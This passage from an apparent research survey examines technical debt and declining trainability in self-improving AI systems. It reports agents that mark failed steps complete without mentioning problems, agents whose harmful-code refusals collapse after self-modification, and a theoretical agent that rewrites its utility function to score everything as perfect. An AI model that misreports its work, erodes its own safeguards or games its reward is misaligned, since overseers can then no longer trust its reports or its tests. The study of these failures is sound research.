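| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (-0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes all earlier tests, new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (-0.5 to +6.1) |

When agents started from their own code, two thirds of attempts began with tests already failing, and almost none of those ended with all tests passing. This is partly true by definition, since an old failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it. But agents in this group also solved the new task, judged separately, 7.6 percentage points less often, so the old failures interfered with new work.

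When the inherited code passed every earlier test, the disadvantage disappeared. The last row excludes tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved by accident, because including them would have made its own code look better than it was. The interval in that row includes losses of at most half a point.

The result is a little less clear for the new task alone. In the same group, agents solved it 1.1 points less often when they started from their own code, with an interval from -3.8 to +1.6, so a debt of two or three points would fit these data. Agents did not need much extra effort to work from their own code, typically using only about 3% more tokens on tasks they solved from both starting points.

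Two cases from the study illustrate the difference between an error and debt. In one, an agent had to add a function that reads a set of file changes from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The agent was then asked to make the program accept strings elsewhere. It copied its faulty method, as agents tend to do with patterns in existing code, and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, it solved the same task.

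In the other case, the agent had to make a scheduling program run on Python 3. The developers had defined the names missing from Python 3 once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the lines that used them at the time. Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next. Code added later relied on the shared definitions, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version because the names did not exist. No test of the program's behaviour at the time of the change would have revealed this problem.

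### How far the result carries

The paired comparison is the best evidence against large debts in agents' code, but it covers only short histories. No task built on more than two of the agent's earlier changes, which leaves hardly any time for the build-up of dependent changes that drives the $n/i$ model. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change altered 17 lines in one file. The loss on new tasks did grow, from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, but accumulating errors could explain this as well as debt could.

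The comparison also has a selection problem, because agents' code passed all the earlier tests mostly in easy sequences. When agents started from the developers' code, they succeeded 54.3% of the time in those sequences and 23.7% of the time in the rest. If debt matters mainly in difficult projects, the comparison would miss much of it, because agents seldom produced fully working code there.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, extended the idea to 280 sequences of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. To measure debt, they had agents retry each earlier request until the code passed its hidden tests, then compared how agents did on the next request when starting from that code and from the developers' code. They also recorded how agents did when nobody checked their work and failed requests accumulated. The table gives the share of next requests that three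 of the models completed.

| Code beneath the request | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' code | 96.5% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Own code, all of it checked | 95.9% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Own code, unchecked, no failed requests | 96.5% | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| Own code, unchecked, one failed request | 93.6% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| Own code, unchecked, two failed requests | 91.9% | 86.0% | 84.4% |
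| Own code, unchecked, three or more | 78.1% | 61.1% | 81.0% |

The gap between developers' code and checked agent code was less than 4 points for every model in that comparison. Earlier failures did much more harm. The lower rows exaggerate this harm somewhat, because hard projects collect more failures, but the same request still failed 9 to 19 points more often on a broken repository than on the developers' code.

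A gap of a few points can still matter over a long sequence of requests. If the figures for Claude Fable 5 were exact and requests succeeded independently, the chance of completing 20 in a row would be $0.951^{20} \approx 37\%$ on developers' code and $0.928^{20} \approx 22\%$ on the agent's own. These are not forecasts, because part of the gap may be chance and requests are not independent. But they illustrate how a self-improving system that makes hundreds of changes could suffer from a debt too small for a three-step study to detect.

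### Why the errors stay

Agents rarely fixed the errors they inherited, though that would be the obvious remedy if old errors do most of the damage. In Cuadron and Gupta's unchecked sequences, agents handling later requests fixed only 14 to 33% of test failures.

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that inherit unfinished work from other agents. The researchers collected 198 results that an agent had submitted as complete although hidden tests still failed. They then gave five other models the original request, with either a clean copy of the code or the earlier agent's result, and no hint that the earlier attempt had failed.

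On DeepSWE, a set of feature requests for real software projects, the median piece of inherited work already passed 98.4% of the tests. Yet the models' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they continued another agent's work than when they started from a clean copy. GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest drop, from 68.9% of tasks completed to 15.4%. On Terminal-Bench, where agents operate a whole machine through typed commands, success rates fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points.

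Starting from a clean copy, the models passed 73 to 88% of the tests that the earlier agents had failed. But in 59 to 88% of the failed DeepSWE attempts that started from inherited work, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the beginning. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. Eleven hidden tests were still failing, although it had passed all of them when it started from scratch.

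Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that an agent judges what remains to be done from the existing work instead of checking that work against the request. Any of the agents could have discarded the inherited changes and started over, but on DeepSWE none did. Starting over would have helped on average, though the agents had no sign that they needed to.

GPT-6-Sol's failures looked more like technical debt. In 11 of 30 sampled failures, it identified what was wrong with the inherited work and tried to repair it, but did not succeed. Three of the other models did so in at most 2 of 30 failures each. Part of GPT-6-Sol's loss therefore came from code that was hard to fix even after the agent had noticed the fault.

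Agents are also poor at judging their own work. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. In Zeng and colleagues' long tasks, agents reported 52% of their failed steps as complete without mentioning any problem. Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. They usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, but when an agent bases a test on a misunderstanding, code with the same misunderstanding will pass it.

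After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one attempt at repair. This raised the share of sequences that ended with everything working from 51% to 59%, and repaired mistakes no longer hurt later requests.

### When inherited work helps

A later agent can benefit from inherited work if each piece has a reliable score. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that builds prediction models for 16 past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site. Each agent starts with a fresh conversation and workspace. Most also receive a copy of an earlier agent's folder, with its code, notes and record of attempts, and may use any of it. A new solution replaces the earlier one only if it scores better on data held back from training.

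Agents that inherited a folder beat the opposing solution in 505 of 714 contests, or 70.7%. Agents that started from nothing won 8 of 45, or 17.8%. This comparison favors the agents that inherited, because an agent that begins by reproducing a good solution needs only a small improvement to win. Tan and colleagues therefore also ran the system without inheritance. That version's solutions beat 65.8% of the human teams on average, compared with 71.1% for the full system. The interval for the difference runs from -0.8 to 12.3 points, so inheritance probably helped, but the experiment does not establish that it did.

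This system shows little sign that technical debt makes later improvements harder to find. The typical inherited folder grew from 105 to 308 text files, but agents consulted it about as often as before, and those that inherited one still won 66% of their contests in the last five rounds. However, inheritance is easy in this setting because no other program depends on an agent's solution, and the next agent can ignore whatever it finds awkward.

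The system needed reliable scores but did not have them in one competition. The competition tested predictions on a later period than the training data covered, whereas the system scored solutions on randomly chosen rows from the training period. Along one line of descent, every change passed the acceptance test and the internal score improved by 10%, but the share of human teams beaten fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the difference in periods caused this mismatch, but they did not test that explanation.

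### How much of the loss is debt

The paired results give a rough division. In Pan and colleagues' study, 1,349 of the 1,996 pairs began with failing tests and lost 7.6 points on the new task. The other 647 lost 1.4 points. The first group therefore contributed

$$\frac{1349}{1996} \times 7.6 \approx 5.1$$

of the 5.6 points, or about nine tenths. Some of that may still be debt, because code that fails a test can also be badly organised. Some of it is neither debt nor faulty code. In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the task before, so the next attempt started with work missing.

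The more certain examples of debt are smaller, such as the extra 7 to 8% of tokens on messy code, the gap of up to 4 points on checked code, and individual cases like the scheduling program. It is well established that erosion and verbosity rise in the code agents write, but so far that rise gives little indication of whether their next task will succeed.

Most of the loss measured so far came from errors that a better test of present behaviour could have caught, which is fairly good news for a self-improving system. If the system keeps the tests for everything it has already built and reruns them after each change, it can reject many of those errors before anything depends on them. However, it needs tests that do not share the agent's own misunderstandings, and such tests are harder to get.

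Debt from infrastructure changes remains largely unmeasured. Trivedi and Schmitt held architecture constant, Pan and colleagues studied mostly small edits, and the long tasks that involve large design decisions had no clean starting point for comparison. An agent can easily rewrite awkward code once it knows what is wrong, but debt in a trained model or its data is much harder to fix.

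## Trained components that become harder to change

If the coding agent has copied a field name into forty tools, a text search will find every copy, but no such search works on a trained model. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes how hard it is to isolate the part of a network that performs a particular function. It also points out that data partly replaces code in these systems, so someone who reads only the code will miss much of what determines the result.

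Technical debt in a model or its data can go unnoticed until someone tries to change it. Training can also raise a model's present score while making the model harder to train further.

### Debt in models and data

The classic account of this debt is a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google. They wrote that "ML systems have a special capacity for incurring technical debt" (quoted in Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*), and they described problems including entanglement, correction cascades and hidden feedback loops.

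Entanglement means that changing one input to a model affects how the model uses the others. Sculley and colleagues summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose the coding agent uses a small model to estimate how long a task will take from the number of files and lines. Big tasks usually have more of both, so training divides the weight between the two inputs. If the agent stops counting files, it has to retrain the model, which changes the estimate for every task, including estimates that were already right.

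A correction cascade begins when someone fixes a model's errors by training another model on top of it. Say the estimates for Java tasks run 10 minutes too high, and the agent trains a second model that subtracts 10 minutes. If the agent later repairs the original model, the final estimates will be 10 minutes too low, and the acceptance test will reject the repair. The test will also reject removing only the second model, because the estimates would then be 10 minutes too high again. The agent gains only by making both changes together, so this is a small case of lock-in.

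In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the data they produce. For example, one model might choose which tests to run while another rates each file's reliability by counting its test failures. A file whose tests rarely run has few recorded failures, so it gets a good rating. If the model that chooses tests learns from these ratings, it will run that file's tests even less often. Both models can keep good scores while bugs build up, because the tests that would find them never run.

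Recent surveys show that researchers and engineers take such debts seriously, but give little idea of how often they occur. Tukur and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and sorted the debts into 31 types. That number depends on how finely the reviewers divided them, and how often papers discuss a debt may not reflect how many systems have it. Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, asked nine practitioners about 34 possible causes of debt in machine-learning code. The practitioners confirmed 30 and considered 24 highly relevant. Fourteen of the 24 concerned preparing data, such as handling missing values. These are informed opinions from a very small group.

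*A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of seven deep-learning frameworks. In that study, inefficient algorithms made up 5.6 to 20.7% of the debt that developers had admitted to, typically in code comments. Developers can admit only to shortcuts they know about, so a count like this would miss most entanglement and feedback loops, which people usually create without noticing.

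### Networks that learn new tasks worse

A network that trains for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call "loss of plasticity". This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of short tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of things apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. On early tasks, networks got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and some did worse.

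Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognise five kinds of images, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they also trained a new network from scratch on the same images. The older network was better at first, which shows that earlier training can help later learning. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

The loss was more severe in a simulated walking robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Its performance rose for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, although the task had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt.

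Several remedies worked in these experiments. One pulls all the weights slightly towards zero during training, and another also adds small random changes to them. Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. It eliminated the loss of learning ability in the experiment with 100 kinds of images. Some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made this loss worse.

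These networks were small, and most of the tasks were artificial. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that only represent individual words. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of text for each, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. They then discarded the copy so that the model itself never learned any Vietnamese.

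Most of the larger models first became better at learning Vietnamese, but all of them eventually became worse. If $P$ is the number of parameters, the turning point came after about

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

language tasks. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters it gives about 9 trillion tokens. A model ten times larger can therefore train about 6.7 times as long before its ability to learn starts to fall.

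This is a much milder problem than the robot's collapse. A model learns Vietnamese best at the turning point, and this ability declines gradually afterwards. The model with 27 million parameters learned Vietnamese worse than it had after the first cycle only once it had trained on 320 billion tokens. The formula is also uncertain for large models, since 7 billion parameters is more than twenty times the largest size tested.

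Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three small models on a steady mixture of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too, though the 27-million-parameter model took longer. Researchers had mostly seen plasticity loss when tasks changed abruptly, which is not how companies usually train language models, so this result removes one reason to hope that such models would keep their plasticity. The cause is still unknown. The team tracked weight size, the share of inactive units and the behaviour of the attention mechanism, but none of these consistently matched the decline.

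### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Companies usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, a much shorter stage, it learns a particular task, such as following instructions. Many teams choose the pretrained model with the best score and expect it to remain the best after fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where this expectation fails. They used OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, because its developers had published copies from many points in its training. The model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test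 and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it was no better than a version trained on half as much text.

Springer and colleagues propose that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small models, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Pretraining also improves the model, so at first the tuned model still gets better overall as pretraining gets longer. Once the extra damage grows faster than the model improves, more pretraining makes the tuned model worse.

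The OLMo comparison is weakened because all its versions came from one training run in which the learning rate changed over time, so they differed in more than the amount of text. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their experiments with small models and still found the effect. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This fits the formula for plasticity loss, which puts the turning point for that size at about 9 trillion tokens. But Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, so a model of that size could be affected if the formula holds.

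Making smaller changes during fine-tuning can reduce or delay the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. A better remedy may be to change pretraining, for example by adjusting weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. At a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, each weight shrinks by 0.01% per step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems.

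| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for the pretraining score | Best weight decay for the score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, a team that picked the setting with the best pretraining score would have chosen the wrong one for the final model. Coding agents showed the same mismatch between present performance and later potential, but here it is in the weights. The table gives the best of a few tested values, so it is better evidence that the mismatch exists than that it is large.

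The results also do not show whether stronger weight decay prevents overtraining. Han and colleagues stopped training at 140 tokens per parameter, while the OLMo-1B version that fine-tuned worse was trained on well over 2,000.

### Reinforcement learning that uses up variety

After pretraining, companies often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Training cannot reinforce an approach the model never tries. Suppose a model uses an unusual but promising method in 5% of its attempts. With eight attempts per problem, it will try the method at least once on about 34% of problems. If training reduces the rate from 5% to 0.5%, the model will try the method on only about 4% of problems.

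Entropy measures this variety. If the model chooses its next token from options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy of the choice is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when two options are equally likely. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked average entropy while training 11 models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Entropy fell towards zero as scores rose. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 steps.

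The relationship between the score $R$ and entropy closely followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. For example, if $a = 10$ and $b = 50$, with scores in percent, the model scores $50 - 10 \times 2.718 \approx 22.8$ at an entropy of 1 and 38.9 at an entropy of 0.1. Even at an entropy of 0, when the model has no variety left, it scores only 40, so nearly all the possible improvement has happened by the time entropy reaches 0.1.

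Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps for one family of models and used it to predict scores over the next 200, typically with an error of about one percentage point. In that setting, a team could estimate early in a run where progress would stop.

Entropy falls because training mostly rewards answers the model already gives often. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, for an entropy of 0.50. Rewarding the common answer might shift the split to 90/10 and lower entropy to 0.33, while rewarding the rare one might shift it to 70/30 and raise entropy to 0.61. Early in training, the model's most common answers are often right, so entropy drops quickly.

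A small fraction of tokens accounts for most of this drop. Cui and colleagues developed two remedies that act only on those tokens. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the training update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. With KL-Cov, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Rewarding the model for higher entropy did not beat the other methods.

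The curve does not set a permanent limit on what a model can learn, because training the same model in a different way led to a higher score. Cui and colleagues also found no clear relationship between entropy and performance once they controlled entropy directly, and they note that other researchers have seen different patterns.

Later work casts further doubt on whether low entropy is a problem in itself. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings, including improvements from deliberately minimising entropy, and questions whether entropy directly affects performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes some runs in which low entropy meant the model was narrowing productively towards good answers, and another in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated without a trend. Clip-Cov slowed the loss of variety but did not prevent every kind of collapse.

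Losing entropy may still have a drawback that the score doesn't measure. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. But entropy fell more slowly on problems unlike those in training, so a model may keep more variety for new kinds of work.

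The evidence on later trainability is also indirect. Cui and colleagues showed that progress levels off within a training run, but they did not train the low-entropy models on a new task. Doing so could show whether the lost variety in their outputs hinders later learning or only limits further gains on the same problems.

### Safety that declined as agents changed themselves

A self-modification can also damage behaviour that the acceptance test does not measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow to do better at ordinary tasks, and calls the harmful side effects "misevolution".

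In one experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and saved the strategies it learned, while its model's weights stayed the same. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. Another system spent 20 rounds improving its programming workflow. Its refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the final workflow, which made three attempts at a solution and combined them, looks harmless. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful.

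Agents that trained on problems they had made up themselves also became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, even when those problems contained nothing harmful. A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety had collapsed by the next check. Periodic safety tests might therefore give early warning of damage in the weights but little warning of a bad lesson in memory.

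Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, and they added a safety instruction to the workflow's combining step.

| What the agent changed | Refusals before | Refusals after the change | Refusals after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each repair recovered only about a quarter of the loss. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

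These were light repairs on 2025 models, so stronger repairs might work better. The results do not show that the agents became harder to improve. Shao and colleagues found the drop in refusals as soon as they tested for it, so an acceptance test that included harmful requests could have caught it before the system kept the change. The study is better evidence that tests on ordinary tasks miss important present problems than that future problems are large.

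### What resetting, replay and rollback can restore

A company can reverse any of these losses from training by loading weights it stored earlier, and giving up the later training may be worthwhile. Going back from 3 trillion to 2.3 trillion tokens discards 23% of OLMo-1B's pretraining, yet the earlier version was better after instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning, a copy saved at step 200 would typically have about three quarters of the improvement and still have a quarter of the entropy, which the rest of the run would use up.

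Rollback is even easier when the change is in an agent's memory or workflow. The coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests still had its original weights, so deleting the saved strategies would bring back its earlier behaviour, but would also delete any useful lessons they contained. The partial repairs were meant to restore safety while keeping those lessons, which is harder.

Replaying old data helps a model keep old knowledge, but it does not seem to preserve the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues' network continued to train on every kind of image it had already seen and still fell behind a fresh network. The language models kept training on the same eight languages and still became worse at learning Vietnamese. Replay is better suited to restoring what the model has forgotten, such as when to refuse. The small gain from safety training shows that a short course may not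 be enough.

Dohare and colleagues preserved plasticity in small networks by resetting little-used units throughout training. Their results show that resets can prevent loss of plasticity, but are weaker evidence about whether resets can repair a network that has already lost much of it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest trying resets in language models.

Training a new network from scratch restores plasticity, and Dohare and colleagues describe it as the usual way to add a large amount of new data. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars. Plasticity loss is therefore a bigger concern for a system that updates the same weights for years than for a series of models that are each trained from scratch.

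These losses can become irreversible if the company deletes the earlier weights and training data. Feedback loops can also leave gaps in the records that careful storage would not prevent. The agent that stopped testing certain files can start testing them again, but its records will still have no results for the months it skipped. A model that learns from those records will keep rating the files as reliable until enough new failures are recorded.

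## What has been proved about self-modification and later learning

In experiments, some trained models became harder to improve, but these results cover only the systems tested. Some researchers have proved theorems about when self-modification is harmless, when learning stays possible and when improvement has to level off in idealised systems. Present systems only partly meet the assumptions of these theorems.

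### Agents that foresee the effects of their changes

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent that can rewrite itself at any moment will avoid harming itself. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action in the world and the policy, or decision rule, that will make its next choice. It can also replace its utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. The agent discounts future utility by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

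Leaving out the notation for past events, a sound estimate of the value of taking action $a_t$ and installing policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is

$$Q(a_t, \pi_{t+1}) = E\big[u_t + \gamma V_{u_t}^{\pi_{t+1}}\big].$$

Here $u_t$ is the next outcome's score under the present utility function, and $V_{u_t}^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value of all later outcomes, scored by the same function, if the new policy takes over. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that uses this estimate "realistic" and compare it with two agents that get part of the estimate wrong.

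| Agent | Policy it expects to act later | Utility function it uses for the future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The one it installs | Its present one | Makes only harmless changes |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent between changes and may damage itself by accident |
| Hedonistic | Either | The one it will have then | Adopts a utility function that rates everything as perfect |

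Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. A hedonistic agent makes the change, because every future position will then get a perfect score. A realistic agent declines, because its later self would play worse chess. An ignorant agent is indifferent, because it expects to play the same way whether or not it makes the change.

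Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges the future by its present utility function. For the "if" part, they prove that when an agent that meets both conditions (a "realistic" agent) starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts acts equally well. Switching to a policy that would act worse in a situation that might arise lowers the expected value, so an agent that always takes the best option never does it. The "only if" part means that harm is possible when either condition fails, though an agent that doesn't foresee the effects of a change may avoid harm by luck.

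A test on present tasks measures only a change's immediate effects, so it can't supply the foresight required. It gives copied field names and shared ones the same score, and an agent without that foresight would also rate them equally.

Foresight also has to extend far enough. Design X from the earlier example scores 60 plus 1 for each part built on it, and design Y scores 58 plus 2 for each part. If these gains continued indefinitely, an evaluator that adds up all future scores, discounted by $\gamma$ per part, would prefer Y when

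$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n\big[(58+2n)-(60+n)\big] = \frac{3\gamma-2}{(1-\gamma)^2} > 0,$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be above 2/3. A test on present tasks corresponds to $\gamma = 0$ and picks X. An evaluator with perfect foresight and $\gamma = 0.6$ also picks X. The theorem counts that choice as harmless, because it measures harm by the agent's own discounted utility.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what every change will do and always finds the best option. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting its policy, because its first policy was already the best. A system that needs to improve does not meet these assumptions. The theorem about the Huxley-Gödel Machine is similarly limited because it requires exact values of metaproductivity, which nobody has.

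Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that fall slightly short of the best choice. If the agent's initial choice loses at most $\epsilon$ of the attainable value, the expected loss from step $t$ onwards can still be as large as about

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

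where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is all the value there is to lose. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ lowers the value at the start by only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so a small error now can include a very large loss later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the attainable value is 10. An agent with an error of 0.01, a tenth of a percent, could lose practically all later value by about step 67. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same percentage error, this takes until about step 689.

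These are worst cases, and a typical agent might do far better. Tětek and colleagues also found that the loss does not grow over time if an agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals. The loss grows when an agent discounts the future and makes imperfect choices. A system that keeps whatever scores best today gives the future no weight at all.

### When learning from examples stays possible

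An agent can foresee the effects of its changes and still be too flexible to learn reliably from limited data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when self-modification preserves the guarantees of learning theory. Learning here means using examples to choose a rule that also works on new examples. If an agent can fit any examples, including random ones, a good fit is no evidence that its rule will work on new ones.

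The VC dimension measures this flexibility, or capacity, as the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, a rule might label each number between −1 and 1 as plus or minus, according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line and changes sign at most once. Such rules can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points plus, minus, plus, so their VC dimension is 2. A polynomial of degree $d$ changes sign at most $d$ times, which gives a VC dimension of $d+1$.

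Suppose an agent fits a polynomial to 20 examples and raises the degree by one whenever this improves the fit. A higher-degree polynomial can match any lower-degree one, so the best fit never gets worse and often gets better. By degree 19, the agent can fit all 20 examples perfectly, even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. In that case it would be right on new examples only half the time, although each increase in degree had looked like an improvement.

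Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ contain every rule the agent could arrive at through changes that its acceptance test allows. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the guarantee of learning survives if and only if there is a finite number $K$ such that

$$VC(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K.$$

For any fixed source of data, an agent with enough examples can, with high probability, come close to the best rule in the reachable set. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $(K + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $K$ is the bound on capacity, $\varepsilon$ is the error the agent can tolerate and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. If capacity is unbounded, no number of examples is enough for every source of data.

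The bound has to cover the whole reachable set at once. An agent that holds a single rule at each step always has a VC dimension of 0, but if it could end up with any rule at all, its reachable set has unlimited capacity.

Unlimited growth requires more than a preference for a better fit. In the polynomial example, the agent would stop by degree 19 because its fit could not improve further. To prove that growth continues forever, Wang, Dorchen and Jin assume that the agent's utility includes a bonus for capacity itself.

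Real computers also have finite storage. A family of $2^n$ rules has a VC dimension of at most $n$, so the set of all scaffolds of up to 10,000 bytes (80,000 bits) around a fixed, deterministic model has a VC dimension of at most 80,000. The practical question is therefore how large the reachable set is compared with the available data.

### The two-gate rule

Wang, Dorchen and Jin turn their result into an acceptance test with two requirements. The changed system must stay within a family of rules, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K$. Its error on $n$ validation examples, which the agent does not train on, must also fall by at least

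$$2\varepsilon_V + \tau, \qquad \varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_V$ is the most that measured error can differ from true error. It counts twice because the old version may look worse than it is and the new one may look better than it is. The margin $\tau$ is the minimum true improvement required of every accepted change.

Suppose the agent may use polynomials up to degree 10, so $K = 11$. It has 10,000 validation examples and accepts a 5% chance of failure. Ignoring a constant in the exact formula, $\varepsilon_V$ is about $\sqrt{14/10{,}000}$, or 0.037. A change must then cut measured error by about 7.5 percentage points plus the margin, which is 8.5 points if the margin is one point.

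If the true error starts at 30% and the best allowed rule has an error of 10%, the agent can accept at most $0.20/0.01 = 20$ changes, because each lowers the true error by at least one percentage point. The limit is much lower if the agent keeps using the same validation examples. Measured error can then start no higher than 33.7% and end no lower than 6.3%, a range of about 27.5 points. Each accepted change lowers measured error by at least 8.5 points, so at most three can pass. With 140,000 examples, the threshold would fall to 3 points and up to seven changes could pass.

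Current coding agents are tested on far too few tasks for this rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its agents on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks. Even with a capacity of 11, the rule would require a single change to raise the score by more than 50 points, but the system gained 30 points in its entire run.

### What the learning guarantee leaves out

The threshold is so high because the guarantee covers every possible source of data and any sequence of proposals. A single planned comparison needs much less evidence. If two versions differ in correctness on 1,000 of 10,000 examples, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 0.3 percentage points, so a one-point gain is fairly convincing. A long series of comparisons requires more caution, but not necessarily a guarantee that covers the worst case.

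Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that deep learning often does far better than such worst-case bounds predict, so an agent that exceeds the capacity cap loses a guarantee but may still learn well.

The guarantee also assumes that all examples come from one fixed source, so it doesn't cover many future costs. Self-improving agents change the work they will do later, and validation examples collected before a change cannot represent the work that follows it.

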